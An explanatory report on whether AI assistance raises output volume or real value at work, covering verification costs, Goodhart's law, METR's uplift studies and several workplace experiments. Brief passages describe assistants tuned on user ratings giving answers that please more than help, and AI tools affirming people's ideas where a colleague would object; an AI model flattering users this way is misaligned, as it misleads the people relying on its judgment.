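# Output volume versus quality in work done with AI assistance

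## Why AI assistance changes what work is optimized for

AI assistants draft text, code and images on request, in minutes and at little cost. Checking a draft, choosing between several and putting one to use still take human time. Anyone who works with these tools, or manages people who do, has to decide whether to aim for more output, better output, or the same output in fewer hours.

An analyst who writes reports for clients might spend four hours drafting each one and two hours checking it against its sources. If an AI assistant cuts the drafting to one hour but doesn't speed up the checking, the whole report takes three hours instead of six, and checking grows from a third of the time to two thirds.

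| | Drafting (hours) | Checking (hours) | Total (hours) | Reports in a 30-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, checked | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Without AI, unchecked | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7.5 |
| With AI, checked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| With AI, unchecked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

Before the AI assistant, an analyst could produce 50% more reports by skipping the checks. With the assistant, skipping them triples the number of reports, and also triples the analyst's pay if the firm pays by the report. The analyst is therefore more tempted to skip the checks, even though the rules haven't changed.

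The everyday term "productivity" covers four different quantities. *Volume* is the number of units produced, regardless of their worth, such as five or ten reports a week. *Speed* is how quickly one unit is produced. In this example, the time per report fell from six hours to three. *Quality* is how well one unit serves its purpose, as judged by experts or users or measured by its later performance. The table does not include it. *Value* is how much all the work is worth to the people it is for, given both its volume and its quality.

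Ten reports are worth twice as much as five only if the clients had ten equally pressing questions. More likely, the sixth report answers a question that is worth three hours of work but not six, so the extra reports add value, but less than their number suggests. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in value at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. A measure of speed can also understate the gain in value, because it misses valuable work that nobody could have attempted without AI.

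The last quantity, *collective diversity*, is how much the outputs of different people differ from one another. A fall in it is called *homogenization*. If twenty analysts use the same assistant, each report may be better than before, but all twenty may share the same structure, sources and blind spot. A client who commissioned several reports to get different opinions would then lose that variety, and grading the reports one at a time would not reveal the loss. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, found this pattern in several fields, with individual creative performance rising as collective diversity fell.

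### Drafting gets cheaper faster than checking does

The analyst's two hours are invented, but measurements of real tasks look similar. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Human experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt at it. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, produced its attempt 90 times as fast as the expert, and graders preferred that attempt to the human's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the rejected ones from scratch, the 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold when the model gets one try, and to 1.39-fold when it gets as many as it needs.

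Newer models win more often, so fewer drafts need redoing, but the 109 minutes of review remain. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if every one of GPT-5's drafts were acceptable and the expert still reviewed each one, the job would go at most 3.6 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole. The comparison somewhat understates the speedup from AI, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the time spent reviewing the human's work, which most offices review too.

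The more recent *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared experts working with and without AI on 220 of the same tasks, and included the time spent on prompting, monitoring, review and correction. The experts with AI took about 23% less time. Their work also seems to have been better. An AI system working by itself matched or beat the unaided experts' work about twice as often as it matched or beat the AI-assisted work, though another AI model did the judging.

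Some of the time that AI appears to save is only shifted to someone else. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it unchecked and finishes in six minutes, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and somebody else will spend time on them later.

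In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use a theoretical model to argue that the cost of automating a task falls with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time and experience, which do not scale in the same way. They caution that a second AI used to check the work may share the first one's blind spots.

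Lijo's own experiment partly supports each side. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs in which Lijo had planted errors, and whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it fixed the figure. But whether it looked depended on the error rate it was given. When told that 3% of drafts contained an error, though the true rate was 30%, the reviewer usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong. When told the true rate, it let no wrong briefs through. An AI can therefore do the checking, but someone has to know how often the drafts are wrong.

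Checking is not always worthwhile. Lijo's threshold depends on four quantities: the share of drafts with a mistake (*q*), the average minutes it takes to find a mistake that is there (*k*), the minutes it takes to repair it (*R*), and the minutes someone downstream loses if it is missed (*c*). The first minute of checking finds a mistake with a probability of about *q*/*k*, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes, so checking is worthwhile while *q* is above *k*/(*c* − *R*). If a mistake takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and someone downstream loses ten hours when it is missed, the threshold is 0.85% of drafts. Below that rate, a sensible analyst stops checking. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below the threshold takes 352 checked drafts in a row without a mistake.

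### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

The value of work is hard to see, so organizations use a *proxy metric*, a quantity that is easy to count and stands in for the goal. For example, they count reports per week instead of measuring how useful the reports are to clients. This proxy was tolerable before AI assistance because each report took six hours of a trained person's attention, so the number of reports roughly tracked the amount of attention. Now that drafts take little effort, the count can rise while the attention per report falls. Software shows a similar pattern, where more code has brought few more releases.

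This is known more generally as *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, follows the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant in distinguishing four mechanisms behind the law, all of which could occur at the analyst's firm.

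The mildest mechanism is *regressional*. Count and value correlate imperfectly, so the analyst with the highest count may owe it partly to having the easiest reports. The *extremal* mechanism appears when the count goes outside its usual range. Clients who read five reports a week may not read thirty. In the *causal* case, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it, the proxy and the goal were correlated without one causing the other. Good analysts may have written long reports because they had found a great deal, so ordering everybody to write long reports will not produce findings. The *adversarial* mechanism is gaming, as when an analyst splits one report into three.

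*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between metric and goal, particularly on how often that gap is enormous. Frequent enormous gaps favor the strong form. The proof assumes that the size of the gap is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and still finds a case in which over-optimization occurs when the gaps have such extremes. AI plausibly makes such gaps more common in office metrics, because it makes extreme scores easy to reach. An analyst who could inflate a weekly count by two or three reports without AI could add thirty worthless ones with it.

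Companies have already run into this with a simple proxy, use of the AI itself. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped almost exactly at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. Amazon employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their usage figures (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon then withdrew the dashboard that ranked them, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

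Goodhart's law applies even when nobody is deliberately gaming the measure. A developer who repeatedly adjusts an assistant until users rate its answers highly is optimizing a proxy, and can end up with answers that please users more than they help them.

### The tools

Most of these tools run on a *large language model*, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making these predictions one after another. The tools differ in how much unread work they give the user at once.

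*Autocomplete* suggests the next few words or lines while a person types, and the person accepts or ignores them. GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, began as autocomplete. A *chat assistant* such as ChatGPT takes a request in ordinary language and returns a whole draft, which the user can ask it to revise. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Claude Code and Codex, two programming agents, can read a project's files, change them and run the tests before the user sees anything.

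Catalini and colleagues think the first uses of AI to spread are those whose output is easy to check. A person can check a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. An agent's afternoon of work is harder to check because the reader took no part in the decisions that produced it.

### What each kind of study can show

In a *laboratory experiment*, researchers give everyone the same task and randomly assign who may use AI. Any difference in time or blind-graded quality beyond what chance would produce then comes from the tool. The weakness is that over 70% of the experiments on AI at work, by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' count, use simple, well-defined tasks, and nobody has to deal with the result afterward. Typical productivity gains are 20–60% in the laboratory and 15–30% in the workplace.

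A *field experiment* also uses random assignment, but in people's actual jobs. METR (2026) reports two in which experienced open-source programmers listed their upcoming tasks and were randomly assigned which ones they could do with AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but that figure is out of date. In the repeat, which began in August 2025, programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. By then the method was failing. Some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

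Even a flawless experiment of this kind can measure only the average effect of AI, because each task is done only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo reanalyzed METR's early-2025 data and found them consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

When a tool wasn't assigned at random, economists often use *difference-in-differences*. They take the change over time in a group that got the tool and subtract the change over the same period in a group that did not. If sales rise 10% in branches with the tool and 4% in branches without it, the estimate is six percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison when the medical-device company halved its target to 100 queries, in some branches earlier than in others. Queries fell by 30%, and about nine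 tenths of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%.

Surveys are inexpensive and broad, and they can capture things that log files don't. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that AI reduced its users' working hours by 3.8%. The correlation between the time people saved and any change in their output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as slack during the working day, which benefits them but would not appear in output statistics. But people are poor judges of their own speed. Programmers in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points, so a survey is better evidence of what people believe and do than of how much faster they have become.

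### The decisions

The analyst's employer now has to make decisions that were unnecessary when each report took six hours. It first has to decide what to measure, since the number of reports per week no longer tracks how much attention they get. Lijo recommends timing the work up to handover, with and without AI, and having someone who does not know which reports used AI audit the finished ones for errors. The firm can then decide how much to check based on the error rate and how much a mistake would harm the client. Deciding what to reward is harder, because people will put effort into whatever the firm counts, including in ways the firm did not want. The firm also has to decide which reports the assistant drafts, who reads them, and whether the analyst spends the three hours saved on each one writing a second report, taking more care with the first, or finishing work earlier.

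## Measuring whether faster work is more valuable work

People whose work gets faster usually change what they work on. An analyst who can write a client note in fifteen minutes with AI will write more notes. The question "How much faster are you with AI?" then has one answer for the tasks the analyst used to do and another for the tasks the analyst does now, and neither has to equal the gain in value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) worked out how the two speedups and the gain in value are related in *Formal Uplift*, a short paper for METR. They call each of the three an *uplift*, meaning the factor by which AI raises speed or value.

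### Three kinds of uplift

Cunningham and Whitfill imagine a worker who has a fixed number of hours and divides them among tasks to produce as much value as possible. AI reduces the time some tasks take, and the worker divides the hours again. Let *t* be the hours one unit of a task takes without AI, and *t′* the hours it takes with AI. Let *x* be the number of units the worker chose to do before AI and *x′* the number afterward, and let *u* be the value of the whole set of work. With Σ for a sum over all tasks, the uplifts are:

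- Uplift on old tasks = Σ*tx* / Σ*t′x*
- Uplift in value = *u*(*x′*) / *u*(*x*)
- Uplift on new tasks = Σ*tx′* / Σ*t′x′*

"New tasks" means everything the person now chooses to do, including work done without AI. Under an assumption explained below, the uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks.

Suppose the analyst's 40-hour week consists of client calls and written notes, each taking an hour, and the value of the week is √(calls × notes). Calls and notes are then worth little without each other; the analyst needs the calls, for example, to find out what clients need from the notes. The best week has 20 of each and a value of 20. If AI cuts the time for a note to 15 minutes, the best plan is still to spend half the week on each task, which gives 20 calls, 80 notes and a value of 40.

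| | Calls | Notes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old week | 20 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| New week | 20 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The uplift is 40/25, or 1.6, on old tasks and 100/40, or 2.5, on new tasks. The uplift in value is 2. An analyst who claims to be 2.5 times as fast is right about this week's tasks but overstates the gain in value by a quarter. A manager who times the old workload understates the gain in value.

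The limits follow from what the analyst could have done instead. With AI, the old week's work takes only 25 hours, so the analyst could have filled 40 hours by doing 1.6 times as much of everything, which is 32 calls and 32 notes, worth 32. The analyst chose a different week, so that week must be worth at least 32, or 1.6 times the old one. Without AI, 40 hours would have been enough for 40% of the new week's work, which is 8 calls and 32 notes, worth 16. The analyst preferred the old week, worth 20, so the new week can't be worth more than 2.5 times the old one. Economists have used this argument since the 1920s, when Konüs applied it to the cost of living.

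Both steps assume that *u* is *homogeneous of degree one*, which means that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value. That is doubtful in many offices, where clients don't have time to read 80 notes. If the week's value were the square root of the figures in the table, it would rise from 4.5 to 6.3, a factor of 1.4, which is below the supposed minimum of 1.6. Yet the analyst would still need 80 hours without AI to produce work of equal value, twice the actual time. The analyst could therefore truthfully claim to do the work of two people, although the employer got only 41% more value. Cunningham and Whitfill define uplift in value both as a ratio of values and as a ratio of times, and the two agree only when doubling the work doubles the value.

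Speed measurements become a worse guide to value the more AI speeds up a task. In an example from a METR companion note, AI makes an engineer five times as fast at code changes but no faster at writing documents. The speed uplift is 1.67 on old tasks and 3 on new tasks, while the uplift in value is 2.24. If AI made the code changes a hundred times as fast, the same formulas would give speed uplifts of 1.98 and 50.5 and a value uplift of 10.

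The worker in the model also knows how much AI helps with each task. Real workers may not, and METR warns that the order of the three numbers can then reverse. Someone who wrongly believes AI speeds up a task will move hours into it. Others expect to get better at using AI, so they use it on tasks where it doesn't yet help.

### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill use the term *Cadillac tasks* for work that was not worth the time it took before AI, and that people now do in quantity because it takes so little time. One of them began building personal apps when Claude Code became able to produce a working one from a single request. The work would have taken months by hand, so the gain felt enormous. But earlier AI tools had already cut that time a good deal, and he had still built almost no apps, which suggests that he didn't value them very highly.

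A dashboard that takes 40 hours by hand and 15 minutes with AI has an uplift of 160. But if the analyst would have spent at most 30 minutes to get it, the gain is 15 minutes rather than 40 hours, because the 15 minutes it took must be subtracted from the 30 it was worth. In general, the gain from a task is the time it would have taken by hand or the most time anyone would have spent on it, whichever is smaller, minus the time it takes with AI.

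A new task is not necessarily a Cadillac task. If an analysis would have taken 2,000 hours by hand, and the firm would have been willing to spend up to 1,000 hours on it, then doing it in ten hours with AI is a gain of 990 hours. A firm that looked only at its old tasks would miss this gain.

A few Cadillac tasks can distort a speed figure. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, although the other nine tenths of the week went no faster.

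METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff and had GPT-5 estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the hours the staff spent. For one person, METR checked eight code changes and found that about three and a half were work this person would not have done without AI. These made up 47% of the estimated hours. In a survey of Anthropic's employees, 27% of AI-assisted work was work they would not have done otherwise. METR treats the range of 1.5 to 13 as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity, partly because GPT-5 usually gave longer times than people did. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a similar warning about its own estimates, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

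The same problem affects estimates for whole economies. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* put the gain at roughly 17%. It used Hulten's theorem, which approximates the gain as the share of time a task used to take multiplied by the logarithm of its speedup. This formula gives the exact answer for the analyst, since ½ × ln 4 equals ln 2, a doubling. For the economy, Anthropic estimated that people regularly use Claude for 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that Claude makes this work five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by ln 5 gives about 0.17.

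METR doubts the fivefold speedup, because Anthropic measured it on the requests people chose to bring to Claude. A translator might paste in the easy paragraphs and do the contract clauses by hand. Claude may well be five times as fast on the easy paragraphs, but the estimate applies that speedup to all the translation work people did before AI. If people have shifted far enough toward the kinds of request that AI handles fastest, the gain in value could be tiny even when the measured speedup is very large.

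Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. The gap between the two may now be smaller. The economist Alex Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman has come to agree with Erik Brynjolfsson that AI is raising national productivity figures.

### What the timed experiments measured

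One way to keep Cadillac tasks out of a measurement is to fix the list of tasks before anyone knows whether AI will be available. METR did this in its early-2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes and found 14% to 51% more of them with AI, but those counts can also rise because an assistant writes wordier code or a programmer splits one change into three.

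The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the programmers', with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

That slowdown is now out of date, because the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work that AI research involves. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because many later estimates also rely on people's beliefs about how fast they work.

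METR's repeat of the trial was larger, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the result. The estimated time savings were 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but the interval for each estimate extended to a 9% increase in time. Programmers were also avoiding work without AI, and METR had probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

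For example, suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 90% on the other half, and all tasks take equally long by hand. If the programmer submits only tasks of the first kind, the experiment will find a saving of 10% when the true figure is 50%. But the experiment didn't necessarily miss an equally large gain in value. Some programmers told METR that they now attempt different kinds of tasks because agents are good at them, so the missing tasks may include Cadillac tasks.

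A reanalysis of the data gives some support to METR's suspicion that the missing tasks had larger speedups. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers' expectations were therefore somewhat predictive, though the speedup was still small on the tasks they were willing to submit.

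METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The speedup is relative to an older AI model, so the gain over having no AI could be much larger. Because everybody did the same task, the experiment can't show whether people with a better model would choose more valuable work.

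### Asking people, and looking at results

METR asked 349 technical workers directly about the value of their work with AI, in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median reported gain was threefold in speed but at most twofold in value. The model predicts this gap if people answer the speed question by thinking of their current tasks.

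METR has several doubts about the size of these gains. The months and fraction questions should have given matching answers but did not. Diminishing returns could explain the mismatch, as they did for the analyst who did the work of two people but produced 41% more value. Respondents could also have been guessing. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly programmers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

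METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It inspected public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or volume than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

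METR recommends asking managers and people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the workers themselves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead favors asking employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they are not a representative sample. Both recommendations are meant to avoid the weaknesses METR (2026) found in a survey Anthropic used in a risk report, including a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing.

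Suh and Oh asked Korean workers for separate estimates rather than a single overall one. The workers picked their main tasks, reported the change in weekly hours for each, and rated their current volume of output against a pre-AI level of 100. About half of the AI users reported little or no change in their hours, and 36% reported producing less than before. The survey found almost no correlation between time saved and change in output.

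The near-zero correlation means that people who saved more time did not tend to raise their output more. It doesn't rule out an average rise in output. The survey also asked about volume, so a worker who spent the saved hour improving a report would show no gain, and the answers date from mid-2025. The value of saved time may also depend on whether it is measured for the worker or the employer. Workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs even when their output stayed the same. In Cunningham and Whitfill's model, workers can spend time on leisure, so an hour of rest counts as value to the worker, though the employer may disagree.

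An organization with a measurable goal can track progress toward it instead of relying on opinions about whether faster work is more valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this for Anthropic, whose goal is better AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

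Volume can roughly indicate value if the assumptions are explicit. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Counts taken early in the process need particular caution because much of the extra code that AI helps developers write is never released, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

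### Scoring quality and effort together

These methods compare people or periods, but Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, score a single session of work with an AI assistant. The score is *z*(*Q*) − *z*(*C*), where *Q* is the quality of the result, *C* is the cost of the interaction, and *z* converts each into standard deviations above or below the average for that kind of task. A session whose result is one standard deviation better than average and whose cost is two above average scores −1.

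The study measured the user's effort in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Tokens the assistant wrote counted half as much as tokens the user typed, because people read faster than they write. An AI judge graded the results from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two of the researchers.

Results of equal quality took very different numbers of tokens to produce. Travel plans with the top grade took from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a roughly 70-fold difference. Longer exchanges went with better results when people wrote the literature review for a research paper (a correlation of +0.55), but with worse results when they analyzed a dataset and drew a chart (−0.48). A firm that rewarded short sessions on every task would therefore discourage useful effort on literature reviews.

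Users' own ratings were a poor substitute for the score. In the charting task, at equal quality, people who had put more into the interaction were more confident in their results (+0.41). People may feel diligent when they spend time with an assistant, whether or not it improves the work.

In the highest-scoring quarter of sessions, the assistant asked probing or clarifying questions in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the lowest-scoring quarter. Users also had to repair misunderstandings less often, 0.22 times per session instead of 0.83. These correlations don't establish that assistants should ask questions before they start, and part of the pattern comes from the formula, because every repair adds tokens, which lowers the score.

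The score also has two limitations for a manager. Token counts leave out the time someone spends checking a result against its sources. A user who accepts a plausible draft unread uses few tokens, and only a strict quality grade will reveal the problem. Because the average score for each task is zero by construction, Imai and colleagues' method can show which sessions went better than others, but not whether the work was worth doing with AI.

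### A procedure for an office

An employer who wants to know whether faster work has become more valuable can combine these methods.

1. Decide whose value counts. If the firm lets people keep some of the time they save, it should record that time as a benefit to them instead of treating it as missing output.
2. Choose the baseline and state it with every result. "Compared with no AI" and "compared with last year's assistant" are different questions. For a comparison with no AI, time records from before the tool arrived are better than asking people to work without it now, because they may be out of practice.
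3. Take a typical month's task list from before AI and time a random sample of those tasks with AI, including prompting and checking. This gives the uplift on old tasks.
4. For the current month's tasks, ask the people who did them how long each would have taken by hand, and the most time they would have been willing to spend on it. Count the smaller number. This keeps a 40-hour dashboard from entering the books as 40 hours saved.
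5. Ask the manager or client who uses the work, "How long would this person have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?" Ask separately how much more the work is now worth, since the answers will differ if returns diminish. Check quality with a blind audit of the kind Lijo recommends.

If somebody reports a gain far above what the task records support, ask to see the work that accounts for it.

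## Judging AI-assisted writing, consulting and advertising

In experiments that randomly assign AI and grade the results blind, the task determines which gains can appear. If everyone writes exactly one press release, AI can only change how long the writing takes and how good it is. When participants make as many ads as possible in 40 minutes, AI can change the number of ads as well as their quality.

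### The first experiments

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals to do two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). After the first task, half of them got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7.

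Everyone wrote one piece per task, so volume was fixed. On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and people with it took 11 minutes (40%) less. Average grades rose by 18%. People with low grades on the first task, which they wrote without help, gained one to two points and saved about ten minutes. Those with high grades saved about as much time, but their grades stayed the same.

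The strong writers could have used the time they saved to improve their work. Noy and Zhang gave some participants a reason to do so by paying an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, but these participants saved as much time as those without the bonus. Another group had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. Their grades rose by about a third of a standard deviation with ChatGPT, though the group was small enough that this could be chance.

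The grades did not measure whether the writing was true. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that needed no precise facts, because thorough fact-checking would have cost too much. The 40% time saving therefore doesn't account for the kind of checking that takes up two of the analyst's three hours.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied customer-support workers whose employer had introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. The workers resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Less skilled workers became faster and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

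One possible reason is that skilled workers accept suggestions that are worse than what they would have written. An advertising experiment by Chen and Chan, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, supports this. In it, 355 people wrote ads for a phone case. Marketing experts wrote worse ads when GPT-4 acted as their ghostwriter, apparently because they stayed too close to its draft. When GPT-4 only commented on people's own drafts, novices' ads improved and experts' ads got no worse.

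### Consulting tasks that GPT-4 could and couldn't do

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They first released the results in 2023. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. Tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

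The researchers gave some consultants a task that GPT-4 could do well and others a task designed to make it fail. For each task, one group worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

The first task was to develop a new product and a plan for selling it, in 18 steps. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the paper, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Because the task had only 18 steps, the number completed could not have risen much further.

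In the second task, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews to reach the right recommendation. Without AI, 84.5% of them got it right. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, an average drop of 19 percentage points.

The researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the 19-point loss doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. But it does show that trained professionals will accept a wrong answer from AI on a problem that most of their colleagues solve without it. To weigh this loss against the 40% gain, a consulting firm also has to decide how much a wrong recommendation costs, because a client who follows one may lose far more than a better-written plan is worth.

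### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

The consultants worked on invented cases, but in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) gave 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, real problems from their own business units. The employees worked for a day in 2024, either alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Some had a tool built on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the last sessions. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts in business and technology scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

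| | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +6.3% | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +9.6% | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +10.2% | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, with half the labor. Adding AI to a pair helped less, and that difference could be due to chance. A company that needs one outstanding product rather than many decent ones might still prefer pairs with AI, which reached the top tenth most often, though their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance.

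The researchers fixed the number of ideas at five, so the experiment can't show whether AI would have raised it, and the paper reports no time savings. People working alone did write more with AI, averaging about 886 words compared with 381 without it. Readers of these proposals therefore get 2.3 times as much text for a quality gain of less than 10%.

The evaluators don't seem to have mistaken length for quality, because longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI. The five initial ideas were also better with AI, which the researchers take as evidence that AI improved the substance and not just the presentation. This is plausible, but people could also have used AI to word those ideas, so better wording may explain some of the difference.

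AI seems to have made people worse at choosing among their ideas. Pairs without AI picked their highest-rated idea about 50% of the time, while participants with AI did so about 37% of the time. Picking at random from the five ideas would have succeeded 20% of the time. The gap between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every group, so the ideas were no harder to tell apart with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI tends to affirm people's ideas where a colleague would object, and that people may understand an idea less deeply when AI helped write it. The chosen ideas were still better on average with AI, because all five were better to begin with.

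### Ads made with an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) measured output volume directly and then tested the work on the public. In October 2024, they asked 2,234 people in the United States to make as many ads for a think tank's annual report as they could in 40 minutes. They randomly paired each person with either another participant or an AI agent running on GPT-4o.

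The partners shared a screen where both could write text, choose a stock photo, generate an image and chat. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to take an action or wait. The agent could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Participants earned $9 and could win $100 prizes based on both the number and quality of ads.

The participants made 11,024 ads. People with an AI agent produced 50% more ads each than people with a human partner, but a pair of people produced more ads in total than one person with an agent.

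| | Ads per team | Ads per person | Minutes from one ad to the next | Minutes of human work per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 7.6 | 3.85 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| One person and an agent | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Replacing the second person with an agent cuts the human work per ad by a third, but each ad takes longer to finish. A manager with a large budget and a tight deadline might prefer two people.

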